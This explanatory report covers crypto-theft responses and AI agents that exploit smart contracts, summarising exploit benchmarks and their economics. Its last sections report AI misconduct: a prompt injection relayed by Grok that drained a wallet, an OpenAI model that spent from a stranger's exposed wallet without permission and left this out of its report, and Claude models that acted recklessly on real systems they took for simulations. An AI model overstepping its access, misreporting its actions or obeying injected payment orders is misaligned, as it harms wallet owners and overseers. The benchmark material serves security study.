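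A council can act faster than a vote of the whole community. Arbitrum's token holders elect a Security Council of 12 people, nine of whom must agree to an emergency action. In April 2026, about two days after a large theft of Kelp's rsETH, the council seized more than 30,000 ETH that the thief held on Arbitrum and moved it to an address from which only a further decision by token holders could release it. The council could act only on Arbitrum, and the thief had already moved much of the money elsewhere. This theft was separate from the one that Yoink interrupted in September, when Kelp imposed a 24-hour freeze.

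A contract's owner is best placed to intervene and can in principle stop a theft while it is happening. K3 had this power at sBOLD but used it only after the bots had finished. The same power could let a dishonest owner, or a thief who stole the owner's key, hold users' money hostage. Balancer had tried to limit this risk by setting a deadline after which many of its trading pools could no longer be paused. When thieves struck in November 2025, monitoring software automatically paused some newer pools, but many older ones had passed their deadline and nobody could pause them.

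### Delays and limits set in advance

A project can avoid some of these decisions by building a delay or a limit into a contract from the start. The rule then applies to everyone and takes effect even if nobody recognizes a theft.

If a contract releases at most *L* dollars an hour and its owners need *t* hours to notice a theft and pause the contract, a thief can take about *L* × *t* dollars. If sBOLD had limited withdrawals to 10% of its money in any hour, the bots could have taken about $340,000 before K3's pause, instead of $3.42 million. But an honest depositor with a large share would also have to wait, and during a theft the thief could use up the whole hourly allowance and keep everyone else from withdrawing.

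Withdrawal limits can greatly reduce losses, as two attacks on the Ronin bridge show. In March 2022, attackers with stolen keys took about $625 million from the bridge in two transactions, and its operators did not notice for six days. Ronin added withdrawal limits when it rebuilt the bridge, and one of them held the bot's withdrawal in August 2024 to about $12 million. The two attacks used different weaknesses, but the limit would have restricted either of them. Operators would still have needed to notice the theft quickly. With a limit of $50 million a day, for instance, six unnoticed days would have cost $300 million.

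A transfer limit also has to cover every route off the blockchain. If Sui Bridge's limit of $7 million a day was already in force when the thief robbed Cetus, the thief must have used other routes for most of the roughly $60 million that left Sui.

A withdrawal delay can help rescuers recover tokens even after a thief has them. The Bybit thieves took 15,000 cmETH, a token that represents ether earning interest elsewhere, along with plain ether. Holders of cmETH had to wait several hours to exchange it for the underlying ether, and the team behind the token used that time to block the withdrawal and recover about $43 million. That was only about 3% of the total theft, because the plain ether had no such delay.

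A delay did not protect Beanstalk, a project that issued a dollar-based token. In April 2022, an attacker published a proposal that would hand over the project's money. The rules required a one-day wait before an emergency vote could put it into effect. Nobody recognized the danger during that day, and the attacker then borrowed enough voting power to pass the proposal. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. A delay helps defenders only if someone reads the pending action and has the authority to cancel it.

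Delays that protect users from sudden or malicious changes can also slow down defenders. In September 2021, an update to the lending service Compound caused it to give some users far too many of its own tokens, with about $80 million at risk. Any correction had to pass through a governance process lasting about a week. During that time, someone used a public function to send the faulty contract more than 200,000 further tokens. Many projects therefore let a small group pause a contract immediately, but require a long public delay before anyone can change it or take its money. At Compound, the power to pause could have stopped the payments while the correction was pending.

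Automatic pauses are faster than waiting for people to act or vote, as the newer Balancer pools showed, but they depend on how well the software detects attacks. LookAhead's live test produced about four unconfirmed warnings for every confirmed one. A project might accept that rate if each false alarm closed a contract for an hour, but it would be harder to accept if the contract held collateral for loans. Borrowers who could not add collateral during a pause might lose what they had already posted if prices fell.

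### Tornado Cash and the BN254 warning

Tornado Cash, the service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, has none of these protections. A user deposits a fixed amount in one of its contracts and keeps a secret. The user later withdraws to a different address with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know the secret for some deposit that hasn't been withdrawn, without revealing which one. The developers gave up their power to change these contracts in 2020.

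On December 6, 2026, Ethereum Foundation researchers warned that Tornado Cash's proofs might no longer be safe. Tornado Cash relies on BN254, an elliptic curve used in cryptography, and the researchers wrote that the curve "should now be treated as insecure." Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that today's computers are enough for an attack. The foundation said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were not affected.

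The researchers did not explain the weakness or what it would cost to exploit. In a separate post quoted by White, Justin Drake wrote that there was a "material chance" that someone could empty Tornado Cash with one forged proof, for far less money than it held. He advised people to assume that well-resourced attackers could already do this. Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time. Two other privacy tools that use BN254, Railgun and Privacy Pools, held about $87 million and $9 million.

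Since nobody can repair Tornado Cash, the foundation told users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks and said "do not panic and do not rush." If an attack is already possible, every day of waiting is a risk, but hurried users are more likely to make mistakes or fall for a fake withdrawal website. The foundation may have considered haste the greater danger for most people.

The warning resembles Multichain's in 2022, because it showed attackers where to look and left each user to act alone. But Multichain's attackers seem to have worked out the flaw from the contracts almost at once. Withholding the details should help more here if rediscovering the weakness takes advanced mathematics and exploiting it takes a lot of computing power, though it cannot help against anyone who already knows the weakness.

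A rescuer who could forge proofs could take the money in Tornado Cash before a thief did, but would have trouble returning it because the system is designed to conceal who owns it. To get their money back, each owner would probably have to reveal the secret behind their deposit, which would also expose the connection they had used Tornado Cash to hide.

Ethereum's community could still intervene through an upgrade, as it did in 2016. The simplest upgrade would disable Ethereum's built-in functions for checking BN254 proofs. That would stop forged withdrawals, but also trap honest users' money and break other projects that use the curve. Moving the money to a new contract would require a decision like the one over The DAO, but for a much smaller share of all ether. At that day's price, $491 million was about 330,000 ETH, or roughly 0.3% of the supply, compared with 14% for The DAO in 2016.

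Many users chose Tornado Cash because nobody could intervene. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, accusing it of laundering money for thieves, but the contracts kept working. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, partly because nobody owned or controlled the unchangeable contracts. That lack of control protected users from a government, but it also means that nobody can now close the contracts while users withdraw.

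It may be hard to tell when a theft has begun. A withdrawal does not show which deposit it comes from, so a thief's first forged withdrawals could look like those of users following the foundation's advice.

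## AI agents that find exploitable flaws by themselves

Pauses, freezes and forks come after somebody has exploited a flaw or, as with Tornado Cash, announced one. The copying bots and research systems described earlier also depended on someone else finding the flaw first. An AI agent that can find a flaw by reading a contract and then write a working exploit does not need an attack to copy.

When AI agents find exploitable flaws by themselves, the race can start as soon as a contract goes live. Defenders who watch for pending attacks get no warning if an agent's operator submits the exploit privately. Small and forgotten contracts also become worth attacking, because an agent can check one for a few dollars, without taking up a skilled person's time.

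### Repeating past thefts in simulation

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, which measures how much money AI agents could steal from smart contracts. The project came out of the MATS research mentoring program and a fellowship at Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude models. The benchmark contains 405 contracts that people exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. It leaves out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on tricking people.

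For each contract, an agent had an hour to work on a private copy of the blockchain, so none of the exploits affected a real one. The agent received the contract's code and a million units of the network's currency to trade with, and it succeeded if it made a profit of at least 0.1 units.

Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. But many of the original exploits were public before the models were trained, so an agent may have remembered an exploit instead of working it out. A separate analysis therefore covered the 34 contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, for a maximum of $4.6 million.

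Xiao and colleagues conclude that agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 on their own. This conclusion applies only to the kind of exploit tested, not to stolen keys or fraud. Every contract in the test also had a flaw, so the agents spent no time on sound ones. A real thief has to search through thousands of contracts to find a flawed one.

### How fast are the agents improving?

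According to the study, the money that agents could take from the 2025 contracts rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million over a year, doubling about every 1.3 months. The share of contracts they exploited rose from 2% to 56%.

However, two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 were worth about $370,000 together, an average of about $22,000 each. If none of the original $5,000 came from the two large contracts, growth from $5,000 to $370,000 in a year would mean a doubling about every two months. This is still very fast, but the 1.3-month figure depends heavily on those two contracts.

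The size of a theft is also a poor measure of how hard it was. Among 48 contracts exploited since the start of 2025, the researchers found almost no relationship between the complexity of the code and the amount stolen, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held. A sudden rise in the dollar total may therefore mean only that a model solved a case where the contract held a lot of money.

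Xiao and colleagues prefer to measure agents by dollars taken rather than success rate, because thieves care about money and because two agents can take very different amounts from the same flaw. In the most valuable case, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking many of the contracts that shared the flaw. The researchers acknowledge that a few cases dominate the total, and this one supplied about 95% of Opus 4.5's.

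Most of BACKRUNNER's live rescues recovered money that the first thief had overlooked. A thief using an agent as thorough as Opus 4.5 would leave less for later copycats and rescuers.

### Two new flaws in live contracts

The researchers also looked for flaws that nobody had reported. They narrowed the 9.4 million contracts deployed on BNB Smart Chain between April and October 2025 to the 2,849 tokens that had public code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available for trading. On October 3, 2025, they ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on private copies of all 2,849.

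Both models found the same two flaws, which would have brought in $3,694 in total. The search with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract:

| GPT-5's search | Amount per flaw found |
|---|---|
| Cost | $1,738 |
| Average revenue | $1,847 |
| Difference | $109 |

The study describes this as proof that profitable autonomous exploitation is technically feasible. The profit was very small, though, and the only cost included in the calculation is that of running the model. A real thief would also have to pay transaction fees, take the money before anyone else did, and hide it. If someone else had taken either of the two sums first, the search would have lost money.

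The cost of finding exploits should fall. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70%, so the same budget would buy about 3.4 times as many exploits. The cost of a whole search may not fall as much, since most of GPT-5's budget went on contracts where it found nothing. A thief could save more by first ruling out contracts unlikely to have a flaw.

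The two contracts show that finding a flaw achieves little by itself. One had about $2,500 at risk. The researchers wrote to its developers, got no answer, and began to arrange a rescue with the Security Alliance. Before they finished, an anonymous white hat took the money and returned it to its owners. For the other contract, the researchers found no way to contact the developer. Four days after the agents found the flaw, a thief found it independently and took about $1,000.

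Other people discovered both flaws at around the same time, although it is unclear whether they used AI. The researchers were four days ahead of the thief but could not use that time because there was nobody to warn. The Safe Harbor Agreement would not have helped much either, since nobody was exploiting the flaw yet.

The security expert Schneier responded to the study in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* by calling human involvement a security feature. A bank employee can hold a suspicious payment while someone investigates. These two contracts paid out automatically, and the researchers could not reach anyone able to stop them.

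### A1 and the value of an early start

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025, revised January 2026) describes a similar system called A1 and works out when using one would be profitable. Gervais and Zhou both work at universities and also list a company, Decentralized Intelligence AG, as an affiliation.

A1 lets a general AI model look up a contract's code and current state, write an exploit and test it on a private copy of the blockchain. If the exploit fails, the model gets feedback on what went wrong and tries again, with up to five attempts in all. This feedback raised the success rate of OpenAI's o3-pro from 14% of runs on the first attempt to 54% within five.

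The tests covered 36 past incidents, with two runs for each of six models. Between them, the models solved 26 of the incidents, for a total of $9.33 million. As in SCONE-bench, most of the total came from one case, a 2021 theft that accounted for $8.59 million. No model solved the other ten incidents, some of which required a long and precise series of trades. On a set of 27 incidents, A1 solved 17, while an established program that automatically tries large numbers of inputs solved 10.

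To estimate whether A1 would be quick enough to prevent a theft, Gervais and Zhou measured how long past flaws had existed before someone exploited them. About five in six went unexploited for more than an hour, and half for more than 24 days. They combined these times with A1's running times in a simulation.

A1's chance of finishing before the attack with a working exploit is 14–47% if it starts at once, depending on the model, and 6–21% if it starts a week later. The paper's summary also gives 6–21% for the later start, but it puts the chance of success for an immediate start at 86–89%, which is the chance that A1 finishes before the attack whether or not it finds anything.

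Dividing by each model's success rate isolates the effect of delay. Waiting a week reduces a defender's chance of finishing in time from 86–89% to about 39%, a drop of somewhat more than half. The drop would probably be larger today, because the simulation uses thefts from before automated search tools were common, and thieves who use these tools will leave fewer flaws unused for weeks.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

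Gervais and Zhou find that thieves can profit from contracts holding $6,000, whereas defenders need contracts holding $60,000. They ask whether AI agents inevitably favor exploitation over defense, and the answer depends on how defenders earn their money.

Their calculation imagines a thief and a defender who both scan every new contract with equally good tools. Each scan costs *c*, a fraction *ρ* of contracts has an exploitable flaw, and a flawed contract holds *V* dollars. Each side gets there first half the time. The thief takes everything, while the defender reports the flaw and receives a share *b* of the money as a bounty. Their average gains per scan are:

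- Thief: *ρV*/2 − *c*
- Defender: *ρbV*/2 − *c*

Gervais and Zhou assume that a scan costs $3 (*c*), one contract in 1,000 has a flaw (*ρ*), and the bounty is 10% (*b*). The thief then breaks even when *V* is 2*c*/*ρ*, or $6,000, and the defender breaks even when *V* is 2*c*/(*bρ*), or $60,000.

The ratio between these thresholds is 1/*b*, so the tenfold gap comes entirely from the assumed bounty of 10%. Cheaper scans or a higher rate of flaws would lower both thresholds in the same proportion. At 30 cents a scan, for example, the defender's threshold would fall to $6,000 and the thief's to $600.

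The difference also grows if each side spends its earnings on more scans. A theft of $100,000 pays for about 33,000 scans, and a bounty of $10,000 pays for about 3,300. A thief who starts with the same budget as a bounty hunter could soon search many more contracts.

The calculation favors thieves by leaving out the risk of prison, the cost of hiding stolen money, and payments to builders for priority. At SushiSwap and sBOLD, builders received about half of what the bots took. A thief who kept only half would need $12,000 to break even, and the gap would shrink to fivefold. But a thief who strikes first, in private and with no rivals, would pay builders much less than half.

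For defenders, 10% may be too high or too low. A developer whom nobody can reach pays no bounty, so an outsider who works for bounties has no reason to run the scan, however much money the contract holds.

SCONE-bench's search provides a rough check on the other figures. It found two flaws in 2,849 contracts, or 0.07%, which is close to the assumed 0.1%. At $1.22 a scan, a thief with one equally good rival would have needed an average of about $3,500 per flawed contract to break even, but the actual average was $1,847. Competition would therefore have made searching contracts of this size unprofitable with the models of late 2025.

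### Would paying defenders differently close the gap?

Gervais and Zhou calculated the thresholds for a thief who keeps everything and for a 10% bounty. The other rows apply their formula to different arrangements.

| Who scans | What they gain from a flaw | Money needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | All of it | $6,000 |
| Outside researcher | 10% bounty | $60,000 |
| Outside researcher | 25% bounty | $24,000 |
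| Outside researcher | 50% bounty | $12,000 |
| Owner, after launch | All of it | $6,000 |
| Owner, before launch | All of it, with no rival | $3,000 |

Raising the bounty narrows the gap but closes it only at 100%, when the owner would have nothing left to protect. A high bounty may still be worth offering, because someone who could steal $20,000 might prefer to report the flaw for $10,000 and not risk prosecution. The formula does not account for that risk.

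A minimum payment would work better for small contracts. If every valid report earned at least $6,000, outside researchers would break even however little the contract held. An owner could reasonably accept this for a contract holding $20,000, where the bounty would be 30%, but for a contract holding $5,000 the payment would be more than a thief could steal.

An owner could also pay for each scan, whether or not it finds anything. A researcher paid more than $3 per scan would then profit on every contract. The owner would take on the risk that a scan finds nothing, but also gains the most when one succeeds. Security firms that charge a fixed fee for an audit already work this way, at much higher prices.

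The tenfold gap is therefore a good reason not to leave defense to researchers who work for bounties. It does not show that AI favors thieves in general, because an owner who scans their own contract has as much to gain as a thief and can start earlier.

### Finding a flaw and using it

In February 2026, OpenAI, Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, a test of how well AI agents find and exploit flaws. Its 120 flaws come from 40 audit contests, in which independent researchers compete to find mistakes in a project's code. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that the best agent in the original study found 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. OpenAI, Paradigm and OtterSec concluded that finding a flaw was the main difficulty and that exploiting it was easier.

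Peng and colleagues doubted this, partly because about 36 of the 40 contests had ended before August 2025 and may have been in the models' training data. They collected 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, when all the models tested were already public. They gave five agents up to six hours on each theft and no hints. The agents had to gather information from a copy of the blockchain, obtain the tokens they needed and finish with a profit.

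None of the 110 attempts to exploit the flaws succeeded. Agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan, or gave up after repeated failures. When agents only had to describe the flaw, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in 13 of 20 cases.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported much better results. It assembled 541 past thefts from nine networks and tested agents separately on finding, exploiting and repairing the flaws. On 200 cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recovered an average of 43.7% of the original thief's profit, at $2.39 per case.

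| Test | Help the agents received | Best result at exploiting flaws |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, cases after training | A million units of currency and up to eight attempts | 19 of 34, by several models together |
| A1 | Large reserves of currency and five tries per run | 26 of 36, by six models together |
| EVMbench | Selected tasks on a local test network | 72.2% |
| Re-evaluation of EVMbench | No hints | 0 of 110 attempts |
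| CyberChainBench | The type and location of the flaw | 43.7% of the original profit, on average |

Hints probably explain much of the difference between zero and 43.7%, since CyberChainBench gave agents the type and location of the mistake to exploit. Better models do not explain it, because Claude Opus 4.6, running in the same software, scored 37.4% in CyberChainBench but failed on all 22 of Peng and colleagues' cases. EVMbench's results also suggest that hints matter. GPT-5.2's exploitation score rose from 62.5% to 95.8% as it received increasingly specific hints.

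Huang and colleagues also turned off the models' safety filters where they could, which an ordinary customer could not do. The test covered only 22 thefts, so a group of agents able to exploit one in ten would still have about a 10% chance of failing on all of them.

The zero is also a poor guide to what agents can do now. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 17.5% for exploitation, and at most about half a year later, GPT-5.5 scored 43.7%. This increase is better evidence of progress than SCONE-bench's dollar total, because every case counts equally in the average, so no single theft can dominate it.

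Recent thefts were harder for the agents to diagnose. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the flaw in 36.3% of cases from before 2025 but in only 20.9% of later ones. Its exploitation score fell much less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. January 2025 is probably too early a cutoff for treating cases as new to the models, as Huang and colleagues do, because SCONE-bench used a cutoff of June 2025 for the older Opus 4.5. Some of the later cases may therefore have been in the training data too, and the agents could do worse on flaws that are new.

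### Evidence from real thefts

Security companies say that thieves are already using AI to find flaws. The published evidence shows that thieves search widely and automatically, but rarely shows what tools they use. Copying a transaction leaves two similar records on the blockchain, but an exploit written with an AI model can look exactly like one written by a person.

The most discussed case is the theft of about $26 million from Truebit, whose contract had been on the blockchain for more than five years. Chainalysis, which sells blockchain tracing services, found that the same address had taken 5 ETH from a smaller project, Sparkle, twelve days earlier. Chainalysis believes the thief was "methodically searching for vulnerabilities" and moved from small targets to a large one, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*.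 The pattern is good evidence of a systematic search, but a patient person with ordinary software could have carried it out.

In DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*, Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn calls the Truebit attack a likely candidate for AI assistance, because AI makes old code easy to search. The article says nobody has confirmed that AI was used. Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken describes identical exploit attempts on many contracts at once and thousands of contracts probed within minutes. He considers this consistent with "scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance," though scripted reconnaissance does not require AI.

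Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* counts 33 thefts from outdated contracts on BNB Chain in the first half of 2026, each worth between $10,000 and several hundred thousand dollars. Beosin, which sells security services, says that attackers use AI to scan such contracts in bulk. The thefts fit that explanation, because cheap scanning would make small, neglected targets worthwhile, but the count doesn't show how the thieves found the contracts.

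These 33 thefts were also a small part of total losses. Even at nearly $1 million each, they would come to less than 2.5% of the roughly $1.4 billion that Beosin recorded for those six months. The ten largest incidents made up 84% of the losses. Two of them, a $282 million theft that relied on deceiving a wealthy individual and a $150 million fraud by an exchange, would not have required agents that read contracts.

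The broadest figure is an index of AI use in crypto crime from TRM Labs, a blockchain intelligence firm. *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged to Enable Crypto Crime* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the index stood at 54 out of 100 in 2026, up from about 28 in 2024. The index covers all kinds of crypto crime, including scams, where criminals can use AI to write messages or imitate people. It does not specifically measure how often thieves use AI to find flaws in contracts.

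All of these companies can gain customers if people fear AI-assisted theft. So can the security platform Firepan, whose co-founder Gerrit Hall told an interviewer that everybody should stop using decentralized finance because AI coding agents had made it too dangerous. Peng and colleagues have the opposite interest, since one of them works at the security firm BlockSec. Their paper concludes that AI cannot replace human auditors and recommends that security firms combine the two.

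The companies may still be right. The simulations show that the method works at least some of the time and costs little, and thieves have strong reason to try it, so some have probably succeeded. Nobody knows how much of the money stolen in 2026 they took with AI's help, and finding out would require better records of what AI agents do. Companies that run AI models could supply these records, but thieves who run a model on their own machines would not.

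### Scanning before launch

Only defenders have access to a contract's code before it is public. An owner who scans the code before launch is not racing an attacker and can correct a mistake without moving anyone's money. Such a scan might have helped with SushiSwap's faulty contract of 2023, since two people independently found the flaw within about 12 hours of the launch.

This advantage grows as more thieves start scanning. Suppose nine thieves and an owner all scan a contract after launch, with equal chances of finding the flaw first. Gervais and Zhou's figures imply that each would need $30,000 at stake to break even, while an owner who scanned before launch would still need only $3,000.

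An owner can also ask the agent to prove that a flaw is real. A1 and SCONE-bench count a flaw only if the agent's exploit makes money on a private copy of the blockchain, so the owner does not have to review false alarms. The tests by Peng and colleagues accepted written descriptions and did not penalize false alarms, so an agent that listed 20 problems, only three of them real, could score well and still waste much of an auditor's time.

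A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a contract is safe. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the best agent missed more than half of EVMbench's flaws. All or nearly all agents found six of the 22 recent flaws, but none found four of the others. The missed flaws usually involved several contracts or an unusual feature of one project. Using more models helped only a little in A1's tests, where the best single model solved 23 incidents and all six together solved 26. Gervais and Zhou also warn that a developer could mislead A1 by planting text in a contract, much as bait misled other AI hacking agents.

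Repairing a flaw is harder for agents than finding it. In CyberChainBench, a repair had to block the original theft and leave ordinary transactions working. GPT-5.5 managed both in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the thefts, but only 1.1% of its repairs also kept ordinary transactions working. Its repairs usually amounted to shutting down the contract. That might be acceptable in an emergency, but an owner who installed such a repair without testing it could lock up everyone's money.

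The greatest weakness of scanning before launch is that contracts often stay the same for years while AI models improve. A contract that passed every test in 2025 may contain a flaw that a model released in 2027 will find easily. Urrutia told DL News that "audited once" was no longer a serious security model, and Ajayi expects projects to test their live contracts continuously with AI agents. Both work for companies that could sell this service, but their argument is sound. At $3 a scan, monthly checks of one contract would cost $36 a year.

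Continuous scanning is useful only if the owner can act on the result. Of CyberChainBench's 541 exploited contracts, only 153 were designed to let their owners replace the code. For the other 388, an owner who discovered a flaw after launch would have had to pause the contract, if it allowed that, or get the money out before anyone else noticed.

Many old contracts no longer have an active owner, so somebody else would have to pay to scan them. GPT-5's search of 2,849 contracts cost nearly as much as the total put at risk by the two flaws it found, so a volunteer could hardly justify repeating it every month to protect contracts holding similar sums. A charity or a network's operators might pay anyway, but they would still face the problem the SCONE-bench researchers had in October 2025, when they knew about a flaw for four days and had nobody to tell.

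## AI agents that can take irreversible actions themselves

The agents tested in SCONE-bench and A1 worked on private copies of a blockchain, so their mistakes cost nobody any money. Other agents control real wallets. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) counted 530,266 registrations under a new identity standard for agents, and 432,913 payments on the Base network through a system that lets software pay for online services. A registration does not show that an agent is active or holds money, and the study found that little money had moved through these systems so far.

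The survey *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents by how much they may do. A conversational agent only looks up information. An instruction-following agent turns a user's command into a transaction, often after asking for confirmation. A goal-directed agent chooses its own transactions over a long period, a kind the survey described as largely experimental. By September 2026, Shen and colleagues had classed 185 projects as agents that trade or manage money autonomously, though they relied on the projects' own descriptions.

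### Lobstar Wilde: a mistake about its own balance

In February 2026, a goal-directed agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 but gave away about $450,000. Its creator, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, had put $50,000 in its wallet and let it trade, post on social media and spend the money as it liked. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens for people who begged it for money.

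In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) traced the mistake to a crash in the agent's session. After Pash started a new one, the agent reread its old conversations and resumed its habits, but it no longer knew that it already owned 52 million tokens. When someone asked for about $320 for an uncle's medical treatment, the agent bought roughly that amount in tokens and only then checked its balance. It assumed the whole balance was the new purchase and sent all of it, about 1,500 times the intended gift.

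*AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, puts the sum at $441,000 and attributes the loss to a misread request. According to Pash's more precise account, the agent understood the request but was wrong about what it owned.

The recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000, according to SolanaFloor, probably because there were too few buyers for that many tokens at once. Neither Pash nor SolanaFloor reports that any of the money came back. The publicity increased trading in the token, and the agent's share of the trading fees brought its wallet to over $300,000 by the end of the day. Those fees came from other traders, and few agents could count on a similar windfall.

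Pash had apparently limited the risk to $50,000, but the agent lost money that strangers had added. A wallet's starting balance is therefore a poor limit on losses when anyone can send it tokens.

### The Grok-linked wallet: an instruction passed between two agents

The second loss, in May 2026, involved manipulation. Bankr runs an agent that makes cryptocurrency transactions in response to written messages, including posts on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

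An attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions. The attacker then used prompt injection, planting text that an AI model treats as an instruction. Grok restated the disguised message as a plain payment order in a public reply, and Bankr's agent carried it out, transferring 3 billion tokens. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

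Bankr's founder said that about 80% of the money had been returned. Why the attacker returned it is disputed. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to a group representing the token's community, the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. If so, the threat of exposure worked here as it did at NEAR Intents. The two sides had not agreed on what would happen to the rest.

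An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok to prevent one AI model from passing injected instructions to another. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the developers left this rule out when they rewrote the agent. Bankr then installed a stricter block. But on May 19, it announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. Bankr locked its system and promised to reimburse the losses. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, again blamed the trust between Grok and Bankr's agent, according to MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*. If he is right, attackers could still exploit that trust despite the new block.

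In both cases, outsiders increased how much the agent could lose. Strangers gave Lobstar Wilde more money, and the attacker expanded what Grok's wallet could do. An operator who reviews an agent's permissions only at the start would miss either change.

### An agent that used someone else's wallet

An agent can also spend money nobody gave it. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a trading app and run it on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. The model needed test tokens to pay the fees, but it had no wallet and no permission to spend any. After failing to get free tokens, it searched for accounts whose recovery phrases (which work like passwords) were public, and paid from one of them.

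The tokens had almost no cash value. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model considered whether it had permission and decided that the tokens' lack of value made spending them acceptable. OpenAI concluded that the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of the owner's consent.

The model also left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found it only in an audit three months later. On a blockchain, operators can check the payments an agent reports against the public record, but only if they know which wallets the agent has used.

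The agent had no wallet of its own, so a limit on one would not have helped. OpenAI responded by cutting off internet access in similar tests and expanding its monitoring.

### Treating a real setting as a simulation

The OpenAI model had correct information that it was on a test network. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models acted on other organizations' real systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

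Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. After a fuller investigation, it judged that the models had acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, tending to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue the task.

The clearest example was Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the setting was real, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognize that the setting was real, which suggests that the model's commitment to the task had distorted its judgment.

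The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were a replica. It stopped once it realized its error, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it did not stop. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. Signs that it did not have permission made it much less likely to continue.

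Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that some part of the situation was fake. Because of this, and because the test software was designed to provoke bad behavior, the percentages do not predict how often these models would do harm in ordinary use.

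Anthropic found no one cause, but suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because much of their training takes place in one. In one training task, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Extra training that rewarded models for, among other things, accepting that a task was impossible reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic left early versions of this training out of the final Mythos 5 and now considers that a mistake.

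### Why 95% certainty may not be enough

Suppose finishing a task is worth *B* dollars, a wrong payment would cost *L* dollars if the setting is real, and the chance that it is real is *p*. Going ahead makes sense only if *B* is greater than *pL*, so *p* must be below *B*/*L*.

If a hypothetical task is worth $100 and a wrong payment would lose $100,000, the agent should go ahead only if the chance that the setting is real is below 0.1%. If the operator could recover 99% of a wrong payment, the loss would be $1,000 and the agent could accept a chance of up to 10%. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a simulation should therefore make the payment only if it is recoverable.

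Ignoring signs that a situation is real matters most when an action is irreversible, because the agent needs to be almost certain before it acts and even a small bias can lead it to the wrong decision. An agent that discovers its error after a recoverable payment can still help correct it. If the research model had completed a transfer, realizing its mistake afterward would not have recovered the funds.

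The Sepolia test network works almost exactly like Ethereum, and the same key controls the same address on both, so a single wrong setting could cause an agent that spends carelessly on Sepolia to lose real money on Ethereum. Mythos 5 sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. Before making a payment, an agent should instead check whether the step would be acceptable if the environment were real. If it always does this, it has less need to decide whether the environment is real.

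### Limits on what an agent can sign

Besides improving an agent's judgment, an operator can restrict what it is able to do. The main proposals are spending limits, narrow permissions, simulation before signing, human confirmation and delayed execution. The table applies them to the two wallet losses. The results are inferences, because none of these safeguards stopped either payment. The limits come from a sample configuration in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey that also recommends requiring several parties to approve high-value actions.

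| Safeguard | Lobstar Wilde | Grok-linked wallet | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of $10,000 per payment and $50,000 a day | Refuses the transfer | Limits the loss to $50,000 a day | Almost none |
| List of approved recipients | Refuses the transfer, but also the agent's ordinary gifts | Refuses the transfer | Almost none, except for new recipients |
| Simulation before signing | Helps only if software compares the result with the intended gift | Little help, since the payment matched the order | Short |
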